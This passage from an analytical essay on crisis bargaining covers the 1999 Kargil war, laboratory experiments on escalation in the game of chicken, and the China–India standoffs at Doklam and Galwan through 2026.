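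Ross accepts that China might have bought these weapons anyway, but he thinks the crisis affected how many it bought and how quickly. The crisis's effect on total military spending is less certain. Scobell notes that China announced the March tests on the day its parliament opened its annual session, and that a display of patriotism was likely to help the generals argue for a bigger budget. But China's economy was growing fast enough to pay for a larger military in any case, so a rise in the budget after 1996 would not show that the crisis caused it.

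### Across the Line of Control

In February 1999 India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled to Lahore, Pakistan, to improve relations. Pakistani soldiers were already occupying, or preparing to occupy, mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. Indian troops left these posts every winter. From there the Pakistanis could fire on the road that supplied Indian forces farther north.

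India discovered the intruders in early May and only gradually realised how many there were. By the end of the month it thought they might hold 70 positions. Pakistan's government said they were Kashmiri militants. Coming so soon after the Lahore summit, the operation left India feeling "betrayed and humiliated", as Open's *Kargil and Clinton* puts it.

On 26 May India began air strikes, and its air force fought Pakistani troops for the first time since 1971. Within days it had lost two fighters and a helicopter. Vajpayee's government ordered its forces not to cross the Line of Control. This made the fighting harder for the infantry, who had to attack uphill under fire when they might have cut the intruders' supply lines from behind.

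Indian air force pilots had little training for fighting at such altitudes, where targets were hard to see and weapons behaved differently. A Carnegie Endowment (2012) summary of work by the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth says they adapted by using better navigation and targeting and by bombing slopes to start avalanches across supply routes. Lambeth credits air power with forcing a Pakistani retreat, but India's army and air force have argued about the credit ever since. Infantry still had to take the peaks one at a time, capturing Tololing in mid-June and Tiger Hill in early July.

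The restriction did not remove the risk of a wider war. On 24 June Indian aircraft may have come within moments of bombing a place where Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, and his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, were meeting troops.

The number of dead is disputed, mainly on the Pakistani side.

| Who gave the figure | Figure |
|---|---|
| India, for its own dead | 527 |
| Musharraf, for Pakistani dead | 357 |
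| Pakistan's army, in a list published in 2010 | 453 |
| An American estimate of Pakistani dead | about 700 |
| Indian claims of Pakistani dead | 737 to 1,200 |
| A report by Sharif's party | 3,000 |
| Sharif | 4,000 |

Musharraf had a reason to give a low figure because he planned the operation, and Sharif had a reason to give a high one because he blamed Musharraf for it. The army's list is the most specific, though it left out some paramilitary troops. Researchers often require 1,000 battle deaths before they count a conflict as a war. India's figure and the army's list add up to 980, so a dataset that used only those two sources would put Kargil just below that threshold.

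### What the planners expected

Only a handful of generals planned the operation. How much Sharif knew, and when, is still disputed. Tellis, Fair and Medby (2001), in *Limited Conflicts Under the Nuclear Umbrella*, used Pakistani writings and interviews to identify likely motives. Pakistan wanted to avenge its defeat in 1971 and India's occupation of the Siachen glacier, and to revive a fading insurgency in Kashmir. It also hoped that its new nuclear weapons would let it permanently change the situation in Kashmir.

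The planners seem to have expected India to accept the loss after some fighting. India had taken Siachen in 1984 without starting a general war, and Pakistan now held high ground that looked almost impossible to recapture. If the fighting grew, the planners expected outside powers to fear a nuclear war and impose a ceasefire while Pakistani troops were still on the peaks.

In terms of chicken, they believed they had made an irreversible first move, leaving India to swerve or crash. India took a third course and fought hard in a small area. Nuclear weapons made a full-scale invasion of Pakistan very dangerous, but they did little to protect Pakistani soldiers in the mountains on India's side of the Line of Control. Vajpayee also had strong reasons to fight, because he had staked his reputation on Lahore and the intruders threatened a road his army needed.

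Outside powers feared a nuclear war, as the planners had predicted, but they put the pressure on Pakistan. Pakistan had crossed a line that both countries had agreed to respect in 1972, and India's decision to stay on its own side made it clear who had crossed it. Even China, Pakistan's closest partner, would not support the operation. Tellis and colleagues describe Pakistani "surprise and shock" at this isolation.

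The cover story made matters worse, because Pakistan could not openly reinforce the men or bargain over their withdrawal while it claimed they were independent militants. Secrecy had helped Pakistan surprise India, but it also meant that few people who might have foreseen the foreign reaction had a chance to object.

### Sharif's way out

In late June, General Anthony Zinni, who commanded American forces in the region, went to Islamabad to press for a withdrawal. He later wrote that retreat looked like political suicide for Pakistan's leaders, and that the Americans offered a meeting with Clinton as a way to save face. According to Firstpost, Clinton told Sharif that he would help only if Pakistan withdrew to the Line of Control. Sharif came anyway, and they met at Blair House in Washington on 4 July.

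Earlier defeats explain Sharif's appeal better than the loss of Tiger Hill, the cause given in an Indian news agency report in The Tribune. Indian troops did not reach the summit until he was already on his way to Washington.

Clinton's adviser Bruce Riedel was the only other person in the room for the main discussion between Clinton and Sharif. Outlook India's *Excerpts*, a book extract, reports that Clinton compared the situation to the Cuban Missile Crisis and that Sharif agreed even one nuclear bomb would be a catastrophe. When the talks stalled, Clinton produced a draft press statement that put all the blame on Pakistan.

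The statement they eventually issued was much gentler. In the White House's *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan* (1999), they agreed that "concrete steps will be taken for the restoration of the line of control", without specifying by whom. Clinton urged a ceasefire once those steps were taken, and promised a personal interest in getting India and Pakistan to resume talks.

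This wording let Sharif present a retreat under fire as an agreement with the American president. His government gave its own interpretation of the meeting, which Frontline's *A firm American demand* calls blatant disinformation. India, however, needed assurance that Pakistan would retreat. The Embassy of India's *Press Release on US-Pakistan Joint Statement* (1999) reported that, according to American officials, the "concrete steps" meant a Pakistani withdrawal, which had to come before anything else.

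India had always rejected outside mediation over Kashmir. It could accept Clinton's because he had adopted its main demand and had not offered Pakistan any territory. The mediation changed how the retreat looked more than what Pakistan gained by retreating. Fighting continued when the Acronym Institute (1999) compiled its account on 10 July. Pakistani forces began to withdraw around the middle of the month, and the war ended on 26 July.

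### Were nuclear missiles ready?

In an essay first published in 2002, Riedel wrote that Clinton told Sharif that Pakistan's military was preparing nuclear-tipped missiles. Dawn's *N-missiles had been readied for launch* describes them as meant to repel a possible Indian attack. Riedel's story made the front pages of *The Washington Post* and *The Times*, and the essay later became a book chapter, *American diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House* (2010).

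Musharraf called any talk of preparing for nuclear strikes preposterous. He wrote in his memoir that Pakistan had tested nuclear devices by 1999 but could not yet use them in the field. He had planned the operation, so he had a motive to deny that it was reckless. His denial also fits badly with the Pakistani foreign secretary's warning during the war that the country would use any weapon it had to defend its territory. If Musharraf was right, that warning was at least partly a bluff.

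Riedel was in a position to see American intelligence, and he was present when Clinton raised it with Sharif. His account is better evidence of what Clinton said than of what Pakistan was doing, because Clinton wanted to frighten Sharif into withdrawing and the intelligence has not been published. The many articles that repeat the claim mostly trace back to Riedel, so they add little independent support.

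Other analysts suspect that American intelligence saw Pakistan dispersing missiles to protect them from air strikes. In satellite images, this could look much like preparation for an attack. Suppose an army preparing to use nuclear missiles would move them 90 percent of the time, and an army that was not would still move them 50 percent of the time for safety. An observer who put the chance of nuclear preparations at 10 percent should then raise it to only about 17 percent after seeing missiles move. Pakistan probably did move some missiles, but the public evidence does not show that it had fitted nuclear warheads to them or that anyone intended to launch them.

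### What the retreat cost Sharif

Sharif took his family to Washington, as if he thought he might not be able to go home. Even then, there was doubt about whether he could keep his promises. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton, Top Pakistani Agree to Steps in Crisis* reported that it was unclear how much control he had over the troops, and Riedel recalled confusion about who was in charge in Islamabad.

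Sharif's opponents at home accused him of giving up in negotiations what soldiers had won in the mountains. This was unfair, because India had already been retaking the peaks. But the army had hidden the extent of its losses, and many Pakistanis did not know how badly the battle was going. Sharif and Musharraf blamed each other. On 12 October Sharif tried to dismiss Musharraf. The army overthrew Sharif, who went to prison and then into exile.

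Kargil was only one cause of the coup. Sharif had forced out the previous army chief a year earlier, and the generals had their own reasons to resist losing another. But the retreat destroyed what trust there was between Sharif and Musharraf. The army was the audience that mattered most to Sharif, and it knew what he had agreed to despite the careful wording of Clinton's statement.

### How the two confrontations ended

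The Taiwan crisis ended in a stalemate in March 1996, with neither Washington nor Beijing giving up its main position. Over the next two years they reached a compromise. Washington accepted public limits on its support for Taiwan, and Beijing settled for those without the new communiqué it had demanded. They left the question of who should govern Taiwan unsettled.

At Kargil both sides held firm and fought a war, so they crashed, but they avoided the much worse war both feared. Pakistan then capitulated, giving up the ground it had seized and receiving only careful wording and a promise of American interest. The larger dispute over Kashmir remained a stalemate.

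China could also stop more easily than Pakistan. It had announced when its exercises would end, so it could finish on schedule and call the operation complete, even if it had quietly cancelled some of the missile launches. Pakistan's soldiers were occupying mountain positions they had no plan to leave, so any withdrawal was bound to look like a defeat.

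## Laboratory experiments since the 1990s

Pakistan and India had been fighting at Kargil for about two months when Sharif agreed to withdraw. The ordinary laboratory game of chicken leaves out the refusals to back down that come before such a decision, but economists have more recently designed games that include them. Experimenters have also varied whether players see each other's moves, talk beforehand or act in teams.

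### Four chances to back down

At the University of Nottingham, Swee-Hoon Chuah, Robert Hoffmann and Jeremy Larner put hundreds of volunteers into pairs and paid the winners small sums. Some pairs played chicken once. Others played an "escalation game" of up to four stages. At each stage a player could back down or carry on, and the difference between the payoffs for backing down and for outlasting the other player grew as the game continued. The last stage had the same payoffs as the one-shot game. In *Escalation Bargaining*, a summary of the early results, Larner (2010) argued that real brinkmanship usually involves gradual and irreversible steps like these, and that they influence how people behave.

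In the one-shot game, 37 percent of players held firm, compared with 79 percent of those who reached the last stage of the escalation game. A press release from the University of Nottingham (2011) describes the 37 percent as having "crashed", but a crash requires both players to hold firm. If players meet at random, the share of pairs that crash is the square of the share of players who hold firm.

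| | One-shot chicken | Last stage of the escalation game |
|---|---|---|
| Players who held firm | 37% | 79% |
| Expected pairs that crash | 14% | 62% |
| Expected pairs in which one player swerves | 47% | 33% |
| Expected pairs in which both swerve | 40% | 4% |

Players at the last stage were about twice as likely to hold firm, so their pairs were more than four times as likely to crash.

Careful players should do the opposite. Someone whose rival has carried on three times has good reason to expect the rival to carry on again, and therefore to swerve. Chuah, Hoffmann and Larner (2011), in *Escalation Bargaining*, found that their rational-choice analysis could not explain the result, and looked for psychological causes.

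### Stubborn players or changed minds?

Players who gave up easily had left before the last stage, so the rate could have risen even if nobody's attitude changed during the game. Fearon identified the same kind of selection effect in records of real crises.

Some arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 37 percent of players would hold firm at the last stage whatever happened earlier, and always reach that stage if their rivals do. The other 63 percent would swerve at the last stage, but some drop out before then.

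| Chance that a player who would swerve at the end carries on at each earlier stage | Share holding firm at the last stage |
|---|---|
| 100% | 37% |
| 80% | 53% |
| 54% | 79% |
| 30% | 96% |

So selection could explain the whole increase if the more cautious players carried on just over half the time at each earlier stage. If they carried on 80 percent of the time, selection would explain 16 of the 42 percentage points.

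A better test is to count crashes among all the pairs that started the game. If selection were the only effect, 37 percent of players would still be willing to go all the way, so 14 percent of all pairs would crash, as in one-shot chicken. A higher figure would mean that escalation had changed what people did. Chuah and colleagues report that outcomes which left both players worse off than they could have been were significantly more frequent in the escalation game. This rules out selection as the whole explanation only if they counted every pair that started, rather than just the pairs at the last stage, as in Larner's summary.

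Stubbornness seems to be a fairly stable trait, which selection requires. *Hot vs. Cold* (Brandts and Charness, 1998) had students in Barcelona play chicken twice with different partners, moving first in one game and second in the other. They did not learn the result of the first game before playing the second. Of the 21 students who started as second movers and chose to answer a swerve with a swerve, 17 then swerved when they moved first. Of the 21 who chose to answer a swerve by going straight, only 8 swerved when they moved first.

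Konrad and Morath (2019), in *Escalation in conflict games*, measured selection more directly, though in a contest with no crash. They recruited 422 people in Munich, most of them students. Two players each invested between 1 and 450 points to try to win a prize of 450, and investing more raised a player's chance of winning. At each stage, there was a one-in-three chance that one of them would receive the prize. Otherwise both moved on to new opponents, for up to five stages.

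In one version, players could ask to leave after the first stage and collect 60 points. About half chose to leave, although players interested only in money should all have stayed. Those who had invested heavily in earlier games were roughly 15 to 24 percentage points less likely to leave. Average investment rose by 23 percent after players had the chance to leave. Konrad and Morath attribute the rise to determined players staying in. However, players they had classed as weakly motivated also invested about five points more after the first stage if they stayed. This may be partly because the more determined of these players were the ones who stayed, and partly because they expected tougher opponents.

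Konrad and Morath also asked players to predict what their opponents would invest. Players who had underestimated their first opponent were more likely to leave, even though they would face someone else next. People who invested more also expected more from others. This link weakened with experience, but players kept relying too much on their own attitude as a guide to everyone else's. In chicken, this habit could make a determined player more cautious, because expecting a rival to be equally determined is a reason to swerve. A cautious player might expect the rival to yield, and so hold firm when that is dangerous.

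### Deciding live or in advance

The Nottingham researchers also looked for psychological effects by running each game in two versions. In one, players made each choice after seeing what had happened so far. In the other, before being paired up, they wrote down what they would do at every stage. Experimenters call this the strategy method.

*Elicitation effects in a multi-stage bargaining experiment* (Chuah, Hoffmann and Larner, 2013) found that decisions leading to bargaining failure were significantly more common when people played live. If players simply followed fixed preferences, the two versions should have produced the same results, because stubborn players would be just as common in both and would last equally long. The difference is the best evidence in these experiments that something besides selection affected the results.

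Chuah favors the explanation that people get used to danger when it grows in small steps. A player who has accepted three increases may accept a fourth, even though the total danger would have seemed unreasonable if it had come all at once. She also suggests that people in a long standoff come to believe that others will think less of them if they waver. Both explanations fit the difference between live and planned play, because planners see all the stages together and commit themselves before any rivalry develops. But people who write a plan may also think harder about the last stage. If so, live players crashed more because they had thought less about where they were heading, and emotion may have had little to do with it.

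Chuah recommends bringing in a third party when negotiations stall, because a newcomer has no earlier refusals to justify. The advice is sensible, but it goes beyond the comparison of live and planned play, and Johnson and Tullar's experiment with mediators gives some reason for caution.

Brandts and Charness had made the same comparison in a much simpler game and found no difference. The first mover chose whether to swerve or hold firm. In the live version, the second mover saw that choice before replying, while in the planned version they wrote down a reply to each possible choice.

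When the first mover held firm, a second mover who also held firm gave up 200 pesetas, a little over a dollar, to take 1,000 away from the other player. Only 5 of 40 players (12.5 percent) did this when responding live, and 4 of 38 (10.5 percent) planned to when choosing in advance. The rates are nearly identical, but with so few players, the true live rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 points below the planned rate to 16 points above it, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect.

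The two studies can both be right, because a person who makes one reply to one move has little time to get used to danger or attached to not giving way. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct response method*, later surveyed 29 comparisons of live and planned decisions. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine had mixed results. Punishment was substantially lower when people planned it in advance. This matters for chicken because a player who crashes into a rival already committed to holding firm accepts a loss to punish that rival.

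A plan may also differ from a live decision for a technical reason. In *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, Chen and Schonger point out that the two methods are equivalent only for the money at stake, while people may care about other things. Someone writing a plan might dislike how it looks to put down "back down at stage two" even if the game never gets there, a concern that a live player doesn't face.

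### Seeing the other player's move

Brandts and Charness's game also gives a rough idea of how much safer chicken becomes when one player moves first. If both players chose simultaneously, the game would have the same mixed equilibrium as Colman's, with each player holding firm half the time and 25 percent of games ending in a crash. In the live version, first movers held firm in half of the 80 games, but only five games, about 6 percent, ended in a crash.

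Given how second movers actually replied, a first mover could expect about 1,275 pesetas from holding firm and roughly 900 from swerving, but half the first movers swerved. Some may have wanted to be fair, and others may have feared an angry reply. They were partly right to hope for fairness in return, because about half of the live second movers answered a swerve by swerving too, although this cost them 200 pesetas.

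Players who choose simultaneously need another way to settle who yields. In 2011 Ryan Oprea, Keith Henwood and Daniel Friedman published an experiment on hawk-dove, biologists' name for a game with the structure of chicken. Players could switch between the two moves at any moment during a two-minute period. When all players were in a single population, play settled close to the mixed equilibrium. When the researchers divided them into two populations and matched players only with members of the other population, play moved towards an equilibrium in which one population mostly held firm and the other mostly yielded. The division gave players a way to coordinate without changing the payoffs.

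In 2002, John Duffy and Nick Feltovich compared three games, including chicken. In some sessions players could announce what they intended to do, and in others they saw what their opponent had done in the previous round. Both announcements and seeing past play made coordination more likely and raised earnings, though which helped more depended on the game.

More information does not always make people safer, though. In *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), pairs of players earned money over several rounds and could spend some of it on weapons. The player with more weapons could strike first, almost wiping out the other's future earnings and ability to strike back. The game differs from chicken because a successful first strike is not a disaster for the attacker. Deterrence worked better when players could not see each other's stockpiles, presumably because an attacker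 could not be sure of having more. A balance of power also helped keep the peace. Trade that benefited both players made confrontation less likely, but did not necessarily prevent an arms race.

### Teams and losing sides

Governments are groups, and their members may disagree about who should bear the burden of holding firm. In *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person, and Two-Person Games of Chicken*, Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir (1997) designed a game with this problem for two teams of two players. A team won if it competed while the other yielded, and both its members shared the benefits. If neither team yielded, the result was disastrous for both. They compared this game with ordinary two-person chicken and with a game for a single group of four.

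In the team game, a player is in effect playing chicken twice. Each team wants the other team to yield, and each player would like a teammate to contribute to the fight instead. The chance to share a victory without contributing can make a team less willing to fight, but the hope that someone else will exercise restraint can make a crash more likely. A two-person experiment cannot capture either effect.

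Real rivals also rarely start equal. Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti (2019), in *Prospect Theory, Fairness, and the Escalation of Conflict at Negotiation Impasse*, studied 316 students in Jena who bargained over 200 points. If a pair failed to agree, one player was due only 10 points while the other kept 200. The disadvantaged player could accept this or escalate, which made both worse off.

In one version, escalating took 58 points from each player. The disadvantaged player then had a 70 percent chance of ending with 32 and a 30 percent chance of losing 48. The average is 8, less than the 10 they would get for doing nothing, yet most players escalated. They escalated less often when it gave them 8 points for certain. Miettinen and colleagues argue that people treat being behind someone else as a loss and take risks to reduce it. Winning the gamble narrowed the gap from 190 points to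 30.

In this version, a poor chance of winning deterred players from escalating more than the higher cost of escalation did, even when the average payoff was the same. The high cost had more effect earlier, during bargaining, and pairs settled most often when they knew that escalation would be expensive. A government may therefore respond to the danger of a crisis before the crisis starts, but give that danger much less weight once it feels it is losing.

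*Power asymmetry and escalation in bargaining* (2011) also found that unequal power led to more escalation, which in that experiment meant repeatedly rejecting offers and causing wasteful delays. Perspective-taking did not reduce escalation.

Inequality alone cannot explain the Nottingham result, because players faced the same final payoffs in both games. But players who reached the last stage had turned down three earlier chances to give way, when the gap was smaller. They might have compared giving way at that point with the better outcome they had refused, and felt the difference as a loss.

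Long contests do not always trap people. In a war of attrition, both sides keep paying until one quits, and the side that stays longer wins the prize. Hannah Hörisch and Oliver Kirchkamp reported in 2010 that players in such contests systematically gave up earlier than theory predicts. In a related auction, where each player made a single bid and paid it win or lose, people bid more than theory predicts. The number of decisions therefore cannot by itself explain the escalation game's results. The game's growing stakes, or the crash at the end, may matter more.

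### How often players swerve

The experiments with comparable figures differ enormously in how often people swerved.

| Experiment and position of the player | Share who swerved |
|---|---|
| Colman, first of 30 rounds | 50% |
| Colman, all 30 rounds | about 40% |
| Nottingham, one-shot chicken | 63% |
| Nottingham, last stage of the escalation game | 21% of those who reached it |
| Brandts and Charness, moving first, live | 50% |
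| Brandts and Charness, replying live to a swerve | just over 50% |
| Brandts and Charness, planned reply to a swerve | 42% |
| Brandts and Charness, replying live to a rival who held firm | 88% |
| Brandts and Charness, planned reply to a rival who held firm | 89% |

Some of this variation comes from the payoffs, since Colman's players had little to lose from a crash. Repetition may also have made them bolder, because a player who expects more rounds with the same partner can hold firm now to encourage the partner to yield later. Players in a one-shot game gain nothing from a reputation for stubbornness.

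The largest difference in the table is between two groups that had both seen a rival hold firm. Almost nine in ten of Brandts and Charness's second movers swerved, compared with about one in five players at the last stage of the escalation game. Selection probably explains part of the difference, since three earlier rounds had removed cautious players from the escalation game. The two groups also had different information. The second movers knew that their rival's choice was final, so holding firm meant a certain crash, while the players at the last stage knew only that their rival had held firm so far and could still hope that the rival would give way.

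## The China–India standoffs at Doklam and Galwan, 2017–2024

India and China, which both have nuclear weapons, tried to limit the harm from clashes on their disputed border by agreeing that their soldiers would not shoot at each other. Experimenters can similarly make a crash in a game of chicken milder by changing one number in the payoff table. In 2017 Indian and Chinese troops faced each other for more than ten weeks at Doklam, in the Himalayas, without bloodshed. In 2020 they fought with clubs and rocks in the Galwan Valley, and at least 24 men died.

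### Rules for an unmarked border

The Line of Actual Control separates the Chinese and Indian armies, but the governments have never marked it on the ground. India says it is 3,488 km long and China says 2,000 km, according to International Crisis Group's *Thin Ice in the Himalayas* (2023). In the west, China holds Aksai Chin, a plateau that India claims, and in the east, India holds a larger area that China claims. China won a war over the border in 1962. The two governments began exchanging maps in 2000 to agree on the line, but each exaggerated its claims and the exchange stopped in 2002. The two sides' patrols therefore walk up to different lines and sometimes meet in between. Some leave cigarette packs or tins at the farthest point they reach.

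A series of agreements governs these meetings:

- In 1993 the two sides promised to respect the line and reduce their forces near it.
- In 1996 they banned gunfire and explosives within 2 km of the line and limited heavy weapons nearby.
- In 2005 they agreed that patrols meeting in a disputed area would hold up banners telling each other to turn back.
- In 2013 they agreed not to follow each other's patrols where they disagree about the line.

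In theory, a ban on firearms should make fights more common but wars less likely. In the earlier example, where a crash (here, a gunfight) has a payoff of −10, each side holds firm 10 percent of the time and 1 percent of meetings end in a crash. If the worst likely result is a brawl, with a payoff of −3, each side holds firm 33 percent of the time and 11 percent of meetings end in a fight. Suppose one gunfight in 20 would grow into a war, but only one brawl in 1,000. Wars would then follow 0.05 percent of meetings without the ban and about 0.01 percent with it.

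Before 2020, the last deaths in a border clash were in 1975. The ban on shooting doesn't fully explain this, because nobody had died in the 21 years before it either. The ban also made troop numbers more important, since an army that cannot shoot needs more men to block a path. International Crisis Group reports that this worried China, because studies found that India had the advantage in troops near the border.

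### Seventy-three days at Doklam

China and Bhutan both claim Doklam, a small area near the point where their borders meet India's. India does not claim it, but a ridge there overlooks the Siliguri corridor, the narrow strip of land that connects India's north-eastern states to the rest of the country. On 16 June 2017, after notifying India twice, Chinese troops began extending a road towards the ridge. Two days later several hundred Indian soldiers crossed into Doklam with bulldozers to stop them.

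Bhutan said the road broke its agreements with China, and India backed Bhutan's view of where the three borders met. China replied that Indian troops had crossed a boundary settled by an 1890 convention. Gupta (2017) pointed out during the standoff, in *Unwinding the China-India Standoff in the Sikkim Himalayas*, that China effectively controlled Doklam. India was supporting Bhutan's claim but also protecting its own corridor, and would have had much less reason to send troops if the road had led somewhere else.

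The soldiers formed human chains facing each other, while both armies moved ammunition closer to the border. A senior Indian officer later said New Delhi had feared all-out war. The general in charge of the area said the government had given the army a free hand to stop the road construction. Chinese scholars doubt that the decision to stop it was so spontaneous. If the general was right, local commanders took a step that could have started a war between two nuclear powers.

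The two governments also had a deadline, because China's president, Xi Jinping, was due to host a summit of the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) in early September and India was threatening to stay away. Xi and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, met in July, and officials held thirteen rounds of talks. International Crisis Group reports that Xi promised to pull back Chinese troops.

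On 28 August India announced an "expeditious disengagement of border personnel" without saying which side's. China's spokeswoman said that India had withdrawn "all the trespassing personnel" (Daily Excelsior, *India, China complete troop disengagement*) and that China would go on exercising its sovereign rights (The Wire, 2017). She did not mention a Chinese withdrawal or say what would happen to the road. In a second statement that day, India said the disengagement was almost complete "under verification" (The Quint, *Doklam*).

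Shukla's *India and China announce end of Doklam standoff* describes the announcements as coordinated. Their wording suited both governments. India wanted the road stopped, and could let its public assume that both armies had left. China wanted the Indian soldiers gone before the summit, and could describe their departure as the end of a trespass. An Indian official quoted in Eastern Mirror presented China's promise to keep patrolling as a return to normal, saying India had never objected to the patrols. The vague wording hid concessions by both sides, whereas similar vagueness at Kargil had softened a retreat by one side.

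### What Doklam settled

The standoff ended in a compromise in which China stopped extending the road and India withdrew its soldiers. A Chinese analyst told International Crisis Group that the episode was humiliating because India had halted the project. China and Bhutan both still claimed Doklam, so the larger dispute remained a stalemate.

China also kept building elsewhere. In July 2017, during the standoff, Tibet's regional government issued a plan for 628 model villages in areas bordering India and Bhutan. Satellite images show that work on more than 200 structures began in 2020 at six disputed places along the China–Bhutan border. India could block the road to the ridge in 2017 because its troops were next to it, but it probably had no similar way to stop construction farther along Bhutan's border. The new construction does not show that China resumed work on that road.

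Neither government seems to have concluded that the other would be more careful after Doklam. A Chinese analyst wrote that the standoff had exposed a "grave disadvantage" in China's border deployments and that military reforms should correct it. An Indian parliamentary committee concluded that China wanted to keep the dispute alive so it could throw India off balance whenever it liked.

### The build-up in Ladakh

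In April 2019 India finished a highway about 10 km from the line in Ladakh, at the western end of the border. That August it made Ladakh a separate territory, and it then published maps that included Aksai Chin. India counted 663 Chinese crossings of the line on foot in 2019, up from 428 in 2015. Chinese analysts counted 1,581 Indian crossings in 2019. Both counts could be accurate, because the two sides placed the line differently.

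Chinese and Indian troops skirmished on 5 May 2020, and about 5,000 Chinese soldiers then advanced into at least three areas where China had not kept a large force before. In the Galwan Valley, Chinese troops set up tents at a bend in the river that both armies had tacitly treated as the limit for patrols. A Chinese scholar says they were responding to an Indian bridge on China's side of the bend, while Indian accounts place the bridge 7.5 km from the Line of Actual Control.

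International Crisis Group thinks China also wanted to frighten India out of challenging its claims, and wrongly assumed that a show of force would not lead to deaths. Indian officials say China never gave them a credible explanation for the advance. The Indian army was surprised but responded by sending more troops.

### The pullback that led to a fight

On 6 June the senior commanders for the area met for the first time and agreed that both sides would pull back in steps. Nine days later their soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley.

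India says Chinese troops tried to put up structures just across the line, and attacked after Indian soldiers stopped them. China says the agreement allowed observation posts on both sides of the bend, and that Indian soldiers crossed into Chinese-controlled ground to check whether a post had come down, burning tents on the way. *Negotiating the India-China Standoff* (Chadha 2024) quotes both governments' statements about the 6 June meeting, but these are too general to show who was right.

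The soldiers fought hand to hand at night, some with nail-studded clubs, and several drowned in the freezing river. Twenty Indians died and 76 were injured, according to the journalist Liu. Eight months later, China admitted to four deaths. That figure is best read as a minimum, because Chadha and International Crisis Group both write "at least four" and Gokhale, a former Indian foreign secretary, calls the number of Chinese casualties unspecified.

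A withdrawal can be more dangerous than the standoff before it. While two armies face each other, each can see where the other is. Once they agree to leave, each needs to know whether the other has gone. In a mountain valley, someone may have to walk over and check, which can look like an advance.

Commanders can also draw different conclusions from the same inspection, depending on how much they already suspected the other side. Suppose a rival that intends to cheat leaves a post standing 90 percent of the time, and an honest one does so 30 percent of the time because it is slow or reads the agreement differently. On finding a post, a commander who had thought the chance of cheating was 10 percent should raise it to 25 percent, while one who had thought it was 50 percent should raise it to 75 percent. After a month of skirmishes, commanders on both sides probably started closer to 50 percent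 than to 10 percent.

At Doklam, the vague language was in the press statements, which the soldiers didn't have to act on. At Galwan, if China's account of the terms is sincere, the two armies disagreed about what the soldiers had to do. Rivals can leave unclear who backed down, but they need to specify which tents and posts must be removed and who may check that they are gone.

### Did the weapons rule prevent a war?

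Firstpost reports that India's foreign ministry cited the 1996 and 2005 agreements to explain why Indian soldiers had not fired. Soldiers kept to the rule against firing even while men around them were being beaten to death, which suggests that they took it seriously. They still made weapons that the rule did not cover.

Both governments also wanted to avoid a wider conflict, so the rule was not the only restraint. Chinese state media said little about the fight. Modi announced that nobody had entered Indian territory, although his own foreign ministry had said that the Chinese were trying to build on India's side of the line. His statement was hard to reconcile with the facts, but it eased the pressure to retaliate by implying that India had no territory to win back.

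The rule against shooting failed eleven weeks later. On the night of 29 August, Indian troops occupied heights south of Pangong Lake, and soldiers fired the first shots in a border clash since 1975. Each army blamed the other for firing first, but the shooting did not spread.

### Heights to trade

India said it had occupied the heights to forestall a Chinese move. Its troops put tanks on passes where no tank had been before. They could now overlook a Chinese garrison and the roads to it.

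Chadha argues that the operation brought China back to serious negotiations. China asked for a meeting of defence ministers, which took place on 4 September. On 10 September the foreign ministers agreed that their troops should disengage quickly, and later that month the commanders agreed to stop sending reinforcements to the front. The timing supports his argument, but he interviewed only Indian officials, who had reason to credit an Indian operation.

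The exchange in February 2021 is better evidence. India left the heights, and China withdrew from the positions it had taken at Pangong Lake. China had wanted India off the heights, so both sides had something to give up. They had made a similar trade in 2013, when Chinese troops left a camp at Depsang, in Ladakh, after India tore down observation posts elsewhere.

The rest of the disengagement took almost four more years.

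| Area | Pullback | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Galwan Valley | July 2020 | Buffer zone without patrols |
| Pangong Lake | February 2021 | Buffer zone without patrols |
| Gogra | August 2021 | Buffer zone without patrols |
| Hot Springs | September 2022 | Buffer zone without patrols |
| Depsang and Demchok | October–December 2024 | Indian patrols resumed |

At Galwan each side withdrew 1.5 km to create a buffer zone and kept only about 30 soldiers just outside it, with another 50 a kilometre farther back. The buffer zones did more than the firearms rule to prevent fights, because they kept patrols from meeting. They also made it hard to say who had retreated. Indian critics complain that the zones took in more land from India's side than from China's, and herders lost grazing land. But the two countries disagree about where the line between them runs, so there is no agreed way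 to measure how much each army gave up.

India gave up the heights before it regained access to Depsang and Demchok. China said those disputes predated 2020 and that the emergency was over. India refused to restore normal relations until Chinese troops stopped blocking its patrols in the two areas. Indian negotiators told Chadha that China hardened its position after each pullback to wear them down.

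By mid-2024 both governments had reasons to settle. India had a newly elected government that was considering more Chinese investment, and Modi and Xi were likely to attend a BRICS summit in October. On 21 October India announced an arrangement for patrolling Depsang and Demchok, and two days later Modi and Xi held their first formal meeting since the standoff began. In its statement on the meeting, China said the two sides would not let specific disagreements affect the whole relationship, but India still held that relations depended on peace at the border. India's foreign minister told parliament in December that disengagement was complete.

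### The border in 2025 and 2026

Modi visited China in August 2025. That month the two sides agreed to set up an expert group to explore settling the less contested parts of the border first, and to open new channels between generals in the central and eastern sectors. The generals responsible for the western sector met in October.

The reinforcements have stayed. Chadha (2026), in *Threading the Needle*, estimates that each side still had 50,000 to 60,000 troops in forward areas in early June 2026, and the governments had not agreed on how to withdraw them. They were still discussing the patrol bans in the buffer zones. India has an interest in resuming patrols there to assert its claims, but this could bring back the encounters that the zones were meant to prevent.

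## What rivals learn from repeated crises

India and China had more soldiers and roads near their border in 2020 than at Doklam in 2017, and the second confrontation was far deadlier. Other rivals have also confronted each other repeatedly over the same territory. A government could conclude from a crisis that both sides should be more careful, or that it should have pushed harder. If governments draw the second lesson, the result is hardening, a rise in coercion from one crisis to the next between the same rivals.

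### Trying harder after a failure

Leng (1983), in *When Will They Ever Learn?*, compared 18 disputes, three successive crises between each of six pairs of states with roughly equal military strength. He expected governments to judge their last strategy by its result, and to explain that result in terms of power and resolve. He predicted that a government would repeat a strategy that had succeeded, but that after a failure it would conclude that it had looked weak and bargain more coercively next time.

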